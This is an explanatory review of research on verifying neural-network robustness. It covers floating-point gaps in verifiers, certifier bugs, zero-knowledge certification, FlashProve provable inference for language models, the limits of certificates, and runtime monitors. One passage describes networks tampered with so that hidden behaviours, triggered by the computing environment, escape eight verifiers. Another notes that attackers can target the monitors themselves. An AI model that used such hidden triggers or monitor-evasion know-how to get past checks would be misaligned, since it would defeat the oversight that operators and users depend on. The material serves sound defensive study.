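Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point form, with an exponent and a fixed number of significant binary digits. Double precision keeps 53 digits, so between 2⁵³ and 2⁵⁴ it can represent only even whole numbers. The sum 2⁵³ + 1 falls halfway between two of them, and the usual rounding rule turns it into 2⁵³. A computer working from left to right therefore finds that

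2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1.

The result of a floating-point calculation depends on its precision as well as the order of operations. Single precision keeps 24 significant bits, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double.

Every neuron adds up many products, often in an order the user doesn't control. Graphics processors split long sums into parts, sum each part in parallel and combine the results. The split can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs the network processes at once. On some systems the order changes from one run to the next.

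### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two meanings of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if every property it proves holds for the exact function on real numbers, even though the verifier computes in floating point. It is practically sound if every property it proves holds for all outputs that the deployed network can produce, given the precision, rounding rule and possible orders of addition on the system that runs it. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic ensures only theoretical soundness, unless the deployed network also uses exact arithmetic.

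Their argument uses only a sum of constants, which any network can contain. Interval analysis accounts for rounding errors with directed rounding, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Consider the sum 1 + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³. From left to right, the partial sums are 2, 2⁵³ + 2 and 2. Double precision represents all of them exactly, so the interval is [2, 2], which is correct for real numbers. But a deployed network might add the same numbers in the order 2⁵³ + 1 + 1 − 2⁵³. It then loses each 1 to rounding and outputs 0, which is outside the interval.

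If the verifier adds the numbers in that second order, directed rounding gives [0, 4], which contains both outputs. Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier always gets a valid lower limit if it follows the order that produces the lowest possible output, and a valid upper limit if it follows the order that produces the highest. They also proved that a verifier that follows the wrong order can miss a possible output if the deployed network may use any order. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest does not always produce the lowest output. They suspect that finding the lowest output is NP-hard, as a closely related problem is.

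More elaborate bounding methods have the same problem. For a sum of constants, CROWN and related methods reduce to interval analysis. Szász and colleagues proved similar results for verifiers based on zonotopes (sets that record how several quantities vary together), although these verifiers compute slightly wider intervals.

### Tests on tampered networks

To test existing verifiers, Szász and colleagues added hidden behaviours to copies of a digit classifier already trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of 0.1. A feature of the computing environment, not the image, triggers the hidden behaviour. The network classifies 98.11% of test digits correctly when the behaviour is inactive and 0.11% when it is active. On the same graphics processor, one copy reached 98.11% when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% when it processed them one at a time.

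The researchers then ran eight verifiers on the first 100 test digits. In the table, "caught" means the verifier certified none of the digits. The last column is for an earlier network, which Zombori and colleagues designed to attack the verifier's own calculations.

| Verifier | Triggered by precision | Triggered by order, easy | Triggered by order, harder | Triggered by order, hardest | Attack on the solver |
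|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | missed | caught | missed | missed | missed |
| MN-BaB | missed | caught | missed | missed | missed |
| β-CROWN | missed | caught | missed | missed | caught |
| GCP-CROWN | missed | caught | missed | missed | caught |
| DeepPoly | missed | caught | caught | missed | caught |
| RefinePoly | missed | caught | caught | missed | missed |
| DeepZ | missed | caught | caught | missed | caught |
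| RefineZono | missed | caught | caught | missed | no result |

No verifier was practically sound, though all of them caught the easy case, in which the network also misbehaves in exact arithmetic. In the hardest case, the network behaves normally in exact arithmetic, so a certificate can be correct for exact arithmetic but wrong for some computers that might run the network. Szász and colleagues attribute the successes in the harder case to luck, such as unusually wide intervals. β-CROWN missed three of the four environment triggers. It is a component of the verifier that has repeatedly won VNN-COMP, despite the competition's heavy penalty for wrong answers.

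These tests assume a dishonest supplier who can choose the network's weights. They do not measure how often rounding invalidates a certificate for an honest network. None of the eight environments tested activated the hardest hidden behaviour. But Szász and colleagues cite work in which reordering the additions alone created adversarial inputs, so inputs very close to a decision boundary may be at risk even without tampering.

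### Errors inside the solver and the certificate

A verifier can also make numerical errors, wherever the network runs. Verifiers such as MIPVerify pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver, which typically works in floating point and accepts constraints that hold only approximately. A numerical error can make the solver discard a part of the search space that contains a violating input. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues designed a network to provoke such errors. As the table shows, only verifiers that use optimisation in some form wrongly certified it, while those based purely on bound propagation detected the violation.

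Rounding errors can also make a certified radius too large, even when the theorem behind it is valid. Suppose a linear classifier has weights (1, 1) and a score of 1 at some input, so the true distance to the boundary is 1/√2, or about 0.7071. A program that keeps three significant digits would store √2 as 1.41 and certify a radius of 0.709. Lowering both coordinates by 0.5013 stays just inside that radius but brings the score to −0.0026, so the certificate is false. Real programs keep many more digits, so the gap between the certified radius and the true distance is much narrower, but an attacker can search for inputs inside it. Jin and colleagues found adversarial examples within certified radii in this way. According to Szász and colleagues, an earlier attack by Jia and Rinard works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precisions.

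Randomized smoothing is less vulnerable to rounding inside the network, because its theorem allows any base classifier, including a random one. But rounding still affects the noise. When a computer adds noise to a pixel and rounds the result, the set of possible results may depend on the pixel's original value. A base classifier could use this dependence to produce different outputs for two inputs whose noisy copies would be almost indistinguishable in exact arithmetic.

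### Flaws in a Lipschitz certifier

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined the published code of GloRo, which trains a network together with its Lipschitz certificate. They found a bug in how the code calculates the Lipschitz constant for networks with small weights. To demonstrate it, they trained a digit classifier with no protection against attacks, then repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which leaves the true Lipschitz constant essentially unchanged.

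After enough repetitions, the code computed a far smaller constant. It certified 98.42% of the 10,000 test digits as correctly classified and robust to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the certified digits. Someone could use this bug to publish a fragile network that anyone running the certifier would believe to be robust.

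A separate bug made the code certify, at every radius, any input whose class scores are all equal, although the margin there is zero. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such an input. For networks with extremely small weights, rounding also made the computed Lipschitz constant exactly zero, which would justify an unlimited radius.

Even with these bugs fixed, GloRo would still compute spectral norms by power iteration, which can underestimate them. Power iteration starts with a random vector v, repeatedly replaces v with MᵀMv, and estimates the spectral norm of the matrix M as ‖Mv‖/‖v‖. That ratio is the factor by which M stretches v. The spectral norm is the largest such factor for any vector, so the estimate can approach it but never exceed it. Because the Lipschitz constant is in the denominator of the radius formula, an underestimate makes the certified radius too large.

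A matrix that stretches one axis by 2 and leaves the other unchanged has a spectral norm of 2. Starting from (1, 1), power iteration estimates this norm as 1.58, then 1.955, then 1.997. Starting from (0, 1), it gives 1 at every step, which would double the radius. Small errors also accumulate across layers. If the estimates for ten layers are each 1% too low, their product is almost 10% too low and the radius is about 11% too large. The product rule often overestimates the true constant by more than that, so many of these certificates may still be true, but the calculation doesn't prove them.

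Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above. It repeatedly replaces M with MᵀM, takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and then takes one more square root for each replacement. The square root of the sum of squares is never less than a matrix's spectral norm, so stopping early weakens the certificate but keeps it valid. For the same matrix, the estimates are 2.236, 2.031 and 2.001.

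### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues built a replacement certifier based on Gram iteration and verified its code in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks programs against written specifications. The certifier computes with exact fractions. To keep them from getting too long, it cuts them off after 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the discarded part. It computes square roots by repeated averaging, using a method whose results are never below the true value. The proof assumes a few standard mathematical facts, such as the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality.

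This rigour reduces certified accuracy very little. For a digit classifier with eight hidden layers, the verified certifier proved robustness at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3 for 95.74% of test inputs, compared with 95.76% for GloRo's unverified code. Attacks showed that true robustness was at most 1.72 percentage points higher. Once the certifier has computed the Lipschitz bounds, checking an output takes about 8 milliseconds, whatever the size of the network.

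The restrictions on the network are a much bigger drawback. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. On CIFAR-10, the network that Tobler and colleagues trained reached a certified accuracy of 35.95% at a radius of 0.141 (36/255), less than half the best figures for unverified certifiers at that radius. Computing its Lipschitz bounds took hours, compared with about 20 minutes for a Fashion-MNIST network.

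A gap also remains between the proof and the running system, because the specification assumes that the scores passed to the certifier are the network's exact real-number outputs, whereas a deployed network normally computes them in floating point. Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that some floating-point problems remain.

Verifying a program has traditionally taken about ten times as much effort as writing it, which helps explain why researchers have rarely verified certifiers. The effort required is falling quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. People still have to check that the specification matches the property they want.

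### Making the arithmetic predictable

Directed rounding is the simplest remedy for errors in a certificate's own arithmetic. In the example with weights (1, 1), rounding √2 up to 1.42 gives a safe radius of 0.704. For the certificate to cover the deployed network as well, bound propagation must use the same order of addition, precision and rounding rule that network uses. Szász and colleagues expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions of this kind. The operator would have to fix the order of every sum, possibly losing some speed, and obtain a new proof before moving the network to a system that calculates differently.

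A verifier could avoid searching for the worst order by using a standard bound from numerical analysis. When a computer adds n numbers in double precision with the usual rounding, in any order, the error is at most (n − 1) × 2⁻⁵³ times the sum of their absolute values. For 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ the bound is about 4, so the result must lie between about −3 and 5, which includes both 0 and 1. The bound is easy to compute but often very loose, and it fails if the deployed network uses a lower precision than the verifier assumed.

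Fixed-point arithmetic removes the dependence on order. It stores each number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, such as 2⁻¹⁶. Adding them is exact as long as the total stays within range. Multiplication still requires rounding, but the error is at most one step each time, and a verifier can account for it. Szász and colleagues mention this as a possible route to practical soundness. The deployed network must also use fixed-point arithmetic, and converting it changes its weights slightly, so the certificate has to cover the converted network. A step that is too coarse can reduce accuracy.

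### Certifying a network without revealing it

Customers who want to check a certificate normally need the network's weights, which many companies keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. A company could use one to prove that a certification algorithm returned "robust" when run on its secret network.

*Azkaban* (2026) identifies a soundness gap in earlier systems of this kind. They ran certification algorithms designed for real numbers in fixed-point arithmetic inside a finite field, where all values are whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. Rounding errors are larger there than in ordinary floating point, so a cryptographically valid proof could confirm that the program had run correctly even though the certificate it produced was false.

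Azkaban performs interval analysis with bounds that remain valid in a finite field. Division needs special treatment because it means something different there. In arithmetic modulo 7, for example, 1 divided by 3 is 5, because 3 × 5 = 15, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. Since 5 does not approximate one third, the system has to prove in another way that a quotient is correctly rounded.

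Azkaban's developers describe it as the first system they know of that certifies robustness in zero knowledge. It supports fully connected and convolutional networks. For a related property, individual fairness, it produced proofs up to 100 times faster than the best earlier system. But the cryptography cannot tighten the interval bounds it relies on.

### Proving which model produced an answer

Even a valid certificate is of little use to a customer if the provider runs a different network. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that addresses this problem for language models. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint tied to one set of weights. Each reply then comes with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced it.

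The tests used Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token (a word or part of a word). *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the main performance figures. Creating the commitment takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. One H100 graphics processor then proves about 110 tokens per second, and checking the proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

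Proving a reply still takes about 70 to 95 times as much graphics-processor time as generating it. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, explains that the speed of 110 tokens per second also depends on proving 24 requests together, which takes nearly four minutes. For a single request, the rate drops to about 17 tokens per second. The prototype limits each request to 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many ordinary uses need. Syzov (2026) reports for the Ukrainian site InternetUA that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy the prototype.

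FlashProve also has a gap between the proof and the running program. Its developers proved the protocol sound in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. They also wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean, which agreed with the fast everyday verifier on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that they do not promise that the technical paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so someone has to compare them by hand.

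A FlashProve proof establishes which model produced a reply, but not that the reply is correct or safe, or that the model would give the same reply to a slightly altered prompt. The proof is just as valid if an attacker's prompt makes the committed model produce a harmful answer, or if the weights already contained a hidden behaviour when the provider committed to them.

To combine FlashProve with a robustness certificate, the certificate would have to cover the same committed weights and arithmetic. Maverick has 200 times as many parameters as the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt, the largest network in the earlier comparison of certified accuracy.

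## What a valid certificate leaves open

Even if the theorem is right, the software has no bugs and the certificate covers the network that actually runs, the certified answer can still be wrong, because the proof doesn't depend on the true label. The certificate may also cover the wrong set of input changes, and a good result on a test set may not carry over to later inputs.

### Certified wrong answers

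A deployed classifier receives inputs that an attacker may already have altered. Cullen and colleagues argue that a certificate gives no information about whether this has happened, since clean and altered inputs can both receive one. Their example is a constant classifier that gives one class a probability of 0.75 everywhere. Randomized smoothing certifies this classifier at every input with a radius of 0.67σ.

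The same thing can happen with a useful classifier. In the linear example, 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, the point (0, 2) has a score of 3 and a certified radius of 0.6. Suppose the classifier is correct to answer "positive" there. An attacker who moves the point a distance of 1, to (−0.6, 1.2), lowers the score to −2. The classifier now answers "negative" with a valid certified radius of 0.4, which is the distance back to the decision boundary.

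A certificate can give a defender reliable information if the attacker has a known limit. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a defender can rely only on the absence of a certificate, which is too strong in this case. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* describes the usual defence, in which the system certifies the input it receives. Suppose the attacker can move an input by at most ε, and the defender accepts an answer only if its certified radius is larger than ε. The clean input then lies inside the certified ball around the received input, so both have the same class and the attack has not changed the answer. In the example, a defender who expects moves of up to 1 would reject the altered point, because its radius is only 0.4.

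When a defender certifies an input that may already have been altered, the certificate has to cover the attacker's changes in reverse. The direction makes no difference for a norm ball, but it matters for the attackers Biggio and colleagues studied, who could add content to a PDF but not remove it. A defender who receives such a PDF needs a certificate that covers removals, because the original had less content.

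Cullen and colleagues accept that a certified prediction stays constant if the attacker's change to the input is within a known limit. But that limit is an assumption about the attacker, and no proof can enforce it. If the clean input is classified correctly with a certified radius of ε, an attacker must change it by at least 2ε to get a wrong answer with the same radius, because the two certified balls cannot overlap. For the common ℓ2 radius of 36/255, the minimum change is 72/255, or 1.3 brightness steps per pixel value when spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image. That is too small to see, so an attacker has little reason to stay within the assumed limit.

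Even if an attacker makes only allowed changes, a certified prediction can be wrong because the classifier was already wrong on the clean input. When the true labels are known, as in a test set, the defender can discard these mistakes, and a certificate for any remaining input proves that no allowed change causes an error. Without labels, the defender knows only how many inputs are certified, not how many of those predictions are correct. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* reports both numbers for randomized smoothing on ImageNet. At a radius of 0.14, a ResNet-50 network received certificates for 70.1% of images but was certified and correct on only 56.1%, so a fifth of the certified predictions were wrong.

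That share falls as the radius grows, to 13% at 0.5 and 10% at 0.75. For a vision transformer with a denoiser in front of it, the share is 25% at 0.5 and 19% at 0.75. At a radius of 0.5, the transformer certified 14 percentage points more images than the ResNet, but only 4 points more with the correct label.

Certificates can also help an attacker. Someone who learns that an input has a certified radius of 0.5 can skip every smaller change when searching for one that fools the network. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to trusted users, but this offers little protection against an attacker who has the network's weights and can compute the certificates.

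### Changes outside the perturbation set

Norm balls leave out many changes that people would consider minor. If an image consists of vertical black and white stripes one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes every value by the full range, so the ℓ∞ distance is 1 and, for an image of CIFAR-10's size, the ℓ2 distance is 55. Small rotations cause similar changes along every sharp edge. A white sticker covering three by three pixels of a black area has an ℓ2 length of 5.2, about 37 times the radius of 36/255, although it covers less than 1% of the image. A second photograph of the same object from another angle is usually even further away.

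An attacker can also make a change that is small in a different norm from the one certified. A certificate for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 covers changes to all 3,072 values at once, but it does not cover a change of 9/255 to a single value. Cullen and colleagues give the general rule for converting between norms and argue that researchers should instead design certificates for the changes that attackers in a given application can make. For example, a verifier can cover rotations by treating the angle as an input and bounding the pixel values over a range of angles. That certificate covers those rotations but not a sticker, and edits to text need another kind of set of allowed changes.

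The certified radius is also hard to interpret without knowing the data. Cullen and colleagues point out that a ball of radius 2 around an input might contain every other example in one dataset and none in another.

### Changes that alter the true class

A perturbation set can also be too large. If it contains an image that people would put in a different class, the certificate guarantees that the network gives that image the same label as the original, which is a mistake. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for such images around handwritten digits.

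Their automated method takes a digit, finds the closest training image of another class after small rotations and shifts, and alters the digit to resemble that image as closely as the perturbation limit allows. They also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the altered images. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4, at least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 37% of the automated images and 88% of the hand-edited ones.

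Tramèr and colleagues ran these images through a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at the same limit. On the 100 automated images, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, consistent with the certificate, but it matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The theorem was correct, but the calculation behind the 87% assumes that every allowed change preserves the correct label, so the figure does not measure how often the network gives the right answer under attack.

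A limit of 0.4 is extreme for pixel values between 0 and 1, since a limit of 0.5 would let an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. But the effect also appears at smaller limits. At 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on 33% of the images whose label had changed, while one adversarially trained at that limit agreed on none. Networks trained at limits below 0.1 were also more vulnerable to these changes than the undefended network.

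Networks can learn this excessive robustness because standard datasets are less varied than real-world data. In the digit dataset, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8, and remains so after changes of 0.4. A network that relies on it does well on the test set but badly on unusual 8s. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

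In general, no radius covers every change that preserves an image's class while excluding every change that alters it. Tramèr and colleagues show two changes to an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch, both with an ℓ2 length of 19. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other adds random noise that is hard to see. A certificate with a radius large enough to cover the noise therefore also covers the pineapple. A distance that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would avoid this problem, but constructing one is as hard as the original classification task. With such a distance and one labelled example of each class, every image could be classified perfectly by finding the nearest example.

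At the radii that current methods certify on photographs, the changes a certificate doesn't cover are probably the larger problem. An ℓ2 change of 36/255 cannot make a photograph of a bird look like a pineapple. The ℓ∞ limits are less reassuring, because Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a change of 16/255, twice the usual limit, made a photograph of a cat look like a patterned shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class.

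### From a test set to later inputs

Certified accuracy is an average over a fixed set of images. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, point out that it is also an estimate of the probability that a new labelled input from the same population will be both correctly classified and certified. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, puts the estimate within 1.4 percentage points of that probability with 95% confidence for 10,000 test images, and within 6.1 points for 500. The bound requires that the test images were drawn independently from the population and that nobody tuned the network on them.

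An estimate of certified accuracy gives no certainty about any particular input, and it doesn't apply to a different population. If certified accuracy is 70% and a tenth of the deployed inputs come from a new camera whose images the method never certifies, certified accuracy falls to 63%.

Mu and Lim propose a different global measure, tower robustness, which is the probability that the network answers correctly on a random input with a random change within the limit. Certified accuracy estimates a lower bound on it. But like probabilistic robustness, tower robustness averages over changes instead of taking the worst one, so every image could still have a successful attack even when the value is high.

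### Proofs over the whole input space

Another approach is to prove robustness for all inputs in advance. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) describes this global property as a relation between several runs of the network, whose inputs can lie anywhere in a given box. A verifier must therefore reason about pairs of inputs, which is much harder than bounding the outputs around a single known point.

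The property still has to exempt inputs near a decision boundary. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) requires two inputs within ε of each other to receive the same class only if the network is confident about both. An earlier definition required this whenever the network was confident about one of them, even if it had little confidence about the other. In the linear example with ε = 1, the newer definition is satisfied if scores beyond ±2.5 count as confident, whereas the earlier one needs a threshold of ±5.

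The tool follows two nearby inputs through the network together and keeps a separate bound on the difference between them. Suppose a layer multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by 3. Bounding each output separately would allow the two outputs to differ by as much as 3. If the inputs differ by at most 0.01, the tool can use that to bound the difference between the outputs at 0.03.

Athavale and colleagues verified networks with 500 neurons, or with six layers of 50, and up to 561 inputs, whereas the previous best method could handle 15 ReLU neurons. These include networks for classifying particles at CERN and recognising human activity from wearable sensors, but they are far smaller than ordinary image classifiers. The verified property doesn't limit how often the network lacks confidence, and a network that is never confident satisfies it trivially.

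### Global guarantees from a sample

Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, give up certainty about every input to cover larger networks. They draw random inputs and record two numbers for each, the network's confidence and the distance to the nearest input with a different class. For any confidence level κ and radius ρ, the bad inputs are those with confidence at least κ and distance below ρ, which lie in a corner region on a graph of the two numbers.

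The method needs a sample that forms an ε-net, where ε is a probability and not a distance. This means that the sample contains at least one point from every corner region whose probability is at least ε. If no sampled input falls in a region, that region must have a probability below ε. Because the regions have such a simple shape, the required sample size doesn't depend on the number of pixels, classes or parameters. It is the smallest s that satisfies

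s ≥ (2/(ε·ln 2)) × (ln(2/δ) + 2·ln(2s) − ln(1 − e^(−sε/8))),

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. For ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, this gives 989,534 inputs, and for ε = 0.0025 it gives 31,635. Testing a single pair of κ and ρ chosen in advance would take only about 53,000 inputs at the stricter setting. The larger sample lets the user choose the pair after seeing the results.

Blohm and colleagues divide ε by a lower bound on how common confident answers are to obtain a statement about those answers. With ε = 0.0001, if at least 1% of inputs reach confidence κ and none of those in the sample has a distance below ρ, then fewer than 0.0001/0.01 = 1% of all inputs with that confidence have a distance below ρ. The parameter δ accounts for the chance that the random sample is unrepresentative. Neither percentage applies to a particular input or concerns correctness, so the constant classifier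 would pass.

The guarantee is also sensitive to changes in the population. If the total variation between the sampled population and the real one is Λ, the 1% becomes

(0.0001 + Λ)/(0.01 − Λ).

This is 12% when Λ = 0.001 and exceeds 100% when Λ = 0.005, so a shift that affects one input in 200 can make the guarantee vacuous.

Blohm and colleagues ran the procedure 230 times on 40 networks and compared the predictions with 10,000 test images. In 211 runs, the results were consistent with the guarantee. However, 150 of the runs measured the distance with PGD attacks, so their results concern resistance to PGD, not proven robustness. These 150 include every run on the largest network, which has 9.5 million parameters. The other 80 runs used sound bounds on digit classifiers with at most 1.66 million parameters, and 78 of them were consistent with the guarantee. The samples were validation images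 with added noise, not independent draws from the real population, which may explain some of the failures.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* limits its low-compute proxy's wrong approvals to 5% of all inputs, rather than 5% of approvals. At a radius of 0.5, the proxy approved 29% of ImageNet images, so up to 17% of those approvals could be wrong under this limit, although the measured rate was below 1%. The error rate can also exceed 5% within individual classes.

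### Assumptions that papers leave out

All of these guarantees depend on assumptions about the attacker, the data or the network, and a user can check only the assumptions that are written down. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) examined how researchers state assumptions for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment such as cars and robots. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024, then labelled each assumption with one or more subjects.

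More than half of the 637 labels concerned modelling, mainly how the authors had simplified the system and whether the model matched it. Sensors and perception accounted for 8.5%, and assumptions specific to neural networks, about their architecture or behaviour, for only about 4%. Papers that stated such assumptions typically gave properties imposed during training, such as a bounded Lipschitz constant. Most papers with a neural component treated it as a generic smooth function.

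The review does not report how many of the systems contained a network, so the 4% is not the share of network-based guarantees that state their assumptions. Some network assumptions may also have been counted under the broad modelling labels, and the selection excluded research on security. The evidence is stronger for a general habit of leaving such conditions implicit than for any precise rate.

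One paper in the review proves that a control system is safe if at most k of any m consecutive sensor measurements are missing, an assumption an operator can check by counting the missing measurements. For neural components, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin ask researchers to report at least a few comparable quantities, such as a Lipschitz bound, the error in the network's stated confidence, or the limits of the conditions in which it is meant to operate.

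## Monitoring at inference time

A monitor is a program that runs beside a deployed network and checks its inputs, internal activity or outputs. A simple one counts missing sensor measurements. Without a monitor, a robustness proof must show that no allowed change to the input alters the network's answer. With a monitor, it only has to show that every allowed change that alters the answer also raises an alarm. This second claim can hold even near a decision boundary, where the first fails.

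The second claim also needs more assumptions. An attacker can target the monitor as well as the network, and a flaw like the one that made GloRo's code certify inputs with equal class scores would let attacks through. Alarms must be rare enough for someone to act on them. The system must also have a safe way to respond to an alarm, which is harder for a car on a motorway, since it can't just stop steering, than for a mail filter that can hold a message for review.

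*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a monitor for neural controllers that checks a learned certificate over a short period ahead while the system runs. In control theory, a certificate is a function of the system's state that shows the system is staying within safe limits. The monitor detected violations in a satellite rendezvous example with little extra computation. It could be combined with shielding, in which another program replaces an unsafe action with a safe one.

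### How many alarms are real

Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of clean inputs, and one input in 10,000 is an attack. A million inputs then contain 100 attacks, of which the detector catches 99. The other 999,900 inputs produce 9,999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are real.

Catching every attack would barely change this share. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to about half, but showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low requires about 30,000 clean test inputs with no false alarms.

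Whether 10,098 alarms are too many depends on what each one triggers. A person who spends a minute on each would need about 168 hours, but the extra work may be negligible if each alarm starts a slower automatic check instead. The 99% detection rate is less reliable than the false-alarm rate because developers usually measure it on known attacks, and someone with a copy of the detector can search for attacks that it misses.

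### Certifying each input or abstaining

A certify-or-abstain system returns an answer only if the certified radius of the received input exceeds ε, the assumed limit on the attacker. GloRo builds this rule into the network with an abstain class.

The check needs little computation when the network has a known Lipschitz constant. The certifier that Tobler and colleagues verified stores, for each pair of classes, a bound on how fast the difference between their scores can change. At run time, it only checks that the top class's score exceeds each other class's score by more than ε times the bound for that pair.

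An attacker who cannot change an answer may still be able to make the monitor abstain. With a Lipschitz certificate, moving an input by ε reduces its certified radius by at most ε. A monitor that abstains when the radius is below ε will therefore still answer if the clean input's radius was above 2ε, but an attacker may be able to make it abstain on other inputs. The largest LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255. Against an attacker limited to 54/255, it would still return the right answer for those images, but perhaps not for the rest.

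Abstentions are also common without any attack. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, randomized smoothing failed to certify 30% of clean ImageNet images at a radius of 0.14, so an abstention is almost no evidence of an attack.

Smoothing took 2,000 runs of the network per image in those tests. The low-compute proxy instead adds noise to the image once and approves the answer if the network's top score exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the developers compute full certificates for 200 to 500 clean images, which need no labels. They count an approval as a possible mistake if the image has no certificate, and choose the lowest threshold for which

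(1 + possible mistakes)/(n + 1) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ),

where n is the number of images, r the radius and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The right-hand side is lower than the permitted error of 5% because an attacker can make a wrong approval more likely by moving the image. For σ = 0.5, it is 2.7% at r = 0.14 and 0.4% at r = 0.5.

With 500 images, the left-hand side is at least 1/501, or about 0.2%, but at r = 0.75 the right-hand side is only 0.08%. No useful threshold meets the condition, which is why the published results for this version stop at r = 0.5. A version that uses 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image can reach r = 0.75, where it approves 39% of images for a vision transformer.

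With a ResNet-50 at r = 0.14, the proxy reduces the work from 2,000 runs to 51, of which 50 choose the label. It approves 56.1% of images, compared with 70.1% for the full certificate. Running the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an image raises the approved share to 72.4%, but takes 829 runs on average. The additional 2.3% of images are ones the proxy approves without support from the sound certificate, though some of those answers may still be robust.

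### Comparing inputs with earlier ones

A monitor can also look for inconsistent answers without examining the network. In *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025) define a sequence of classifications as robust if any two inputs within ε of each other received the same class. Their tool, Clemont, stores every input and answer, and for each new input it reports all earlier inputs within ε that received a different class.

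The simplest algorithm compares the new input with every stored one. With a million stored CIFAR-10 images of 3,072 values each, checking a new image takes about three billion steps. Storing those images at one byte per value takes about 3 gigabytes. A million ImageNet images of 150,528 values each would take about 150 gigabytes.

A k-d tree is meant to avoid most of these comparisons. It repeatedly divides the input space in two, so that a search can skip regions too far from the new input. With n stored inputs and d values per input, the number of inputs a search has to examine grows roughly as n^(1−1/d). For a million inputs, this is about 316,000 when d = 12 but more than 995,000 when d = 3,072, so the tree avoids almost no comparisons for images. It also has to be rebuilt as inputs arrive, so Clemont searches the newest inputs one by one and adds them to the tree in batches.

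Another of Clemont's algorithms works only for the ℓ∞ norm. It cuts the range of each value into intervals of width ε and uses a binary decision diagram, a compact way to store logical functions, to record which combinations of intervals have occurred. Two inputs within ε of each other must fall into the same or neighbouring intervals for every value. But inputs in neighbouring intervals can be more than ε apart. With ε = 1, for example, 34.0 and 35.9 fall into neighbouring intervals but are 1.9 apart. Clemont therefore computes exact distances for the remaining candidates.

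The ℓ∞ norm also makes the work easy to divide among processors. Each processor searches for neighbours using only some of the values, and the true neighbours are the inputs that every processor finds.

Gupta and colleagues tested Clemont on sequences of images that included altered copies. On CIFAR-10, with alterations limited to 8/255, the violation rate was 0.948 for an undefended network and 0.196 for the adversarially trained network of Bartoldson and colleagues. On ImageNet, with alterations limited to 4/255, the rates were 0.767 for an undefended network and 0.186 for a robust one. These figures are almost certainly fractions, although the published table labels them as percentages. An undefended network should fail on most attacked images, and Bartoldson and colleagues' network should fail on at most about a quarter, since it is 74% accurate under attack.

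On 10,000 ImageNet images, the k-d tree took 37.7 seconds per image with one thread and 0.62 seconds with 16, and used at least 65 gigabytes of memory. Gupta and colleagues report that direct comparison did better than the alternatives on all the benchmark datasets, and attribute this to the small number of inputs. On 10.5 million physics records, the decision diagrams were fastest with few features and a large ε.

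An alarm from Clemont proves that the network is not globally robust, because it comes with two inputs that break the rule. It doesn't show which answer is wrong or whether anyone attacked the system. But on CIFAR-10 at least one answer is probably wrong, since the closest training images with different labels are 54/255 apart, far more than the monitor's limit of 8/255.

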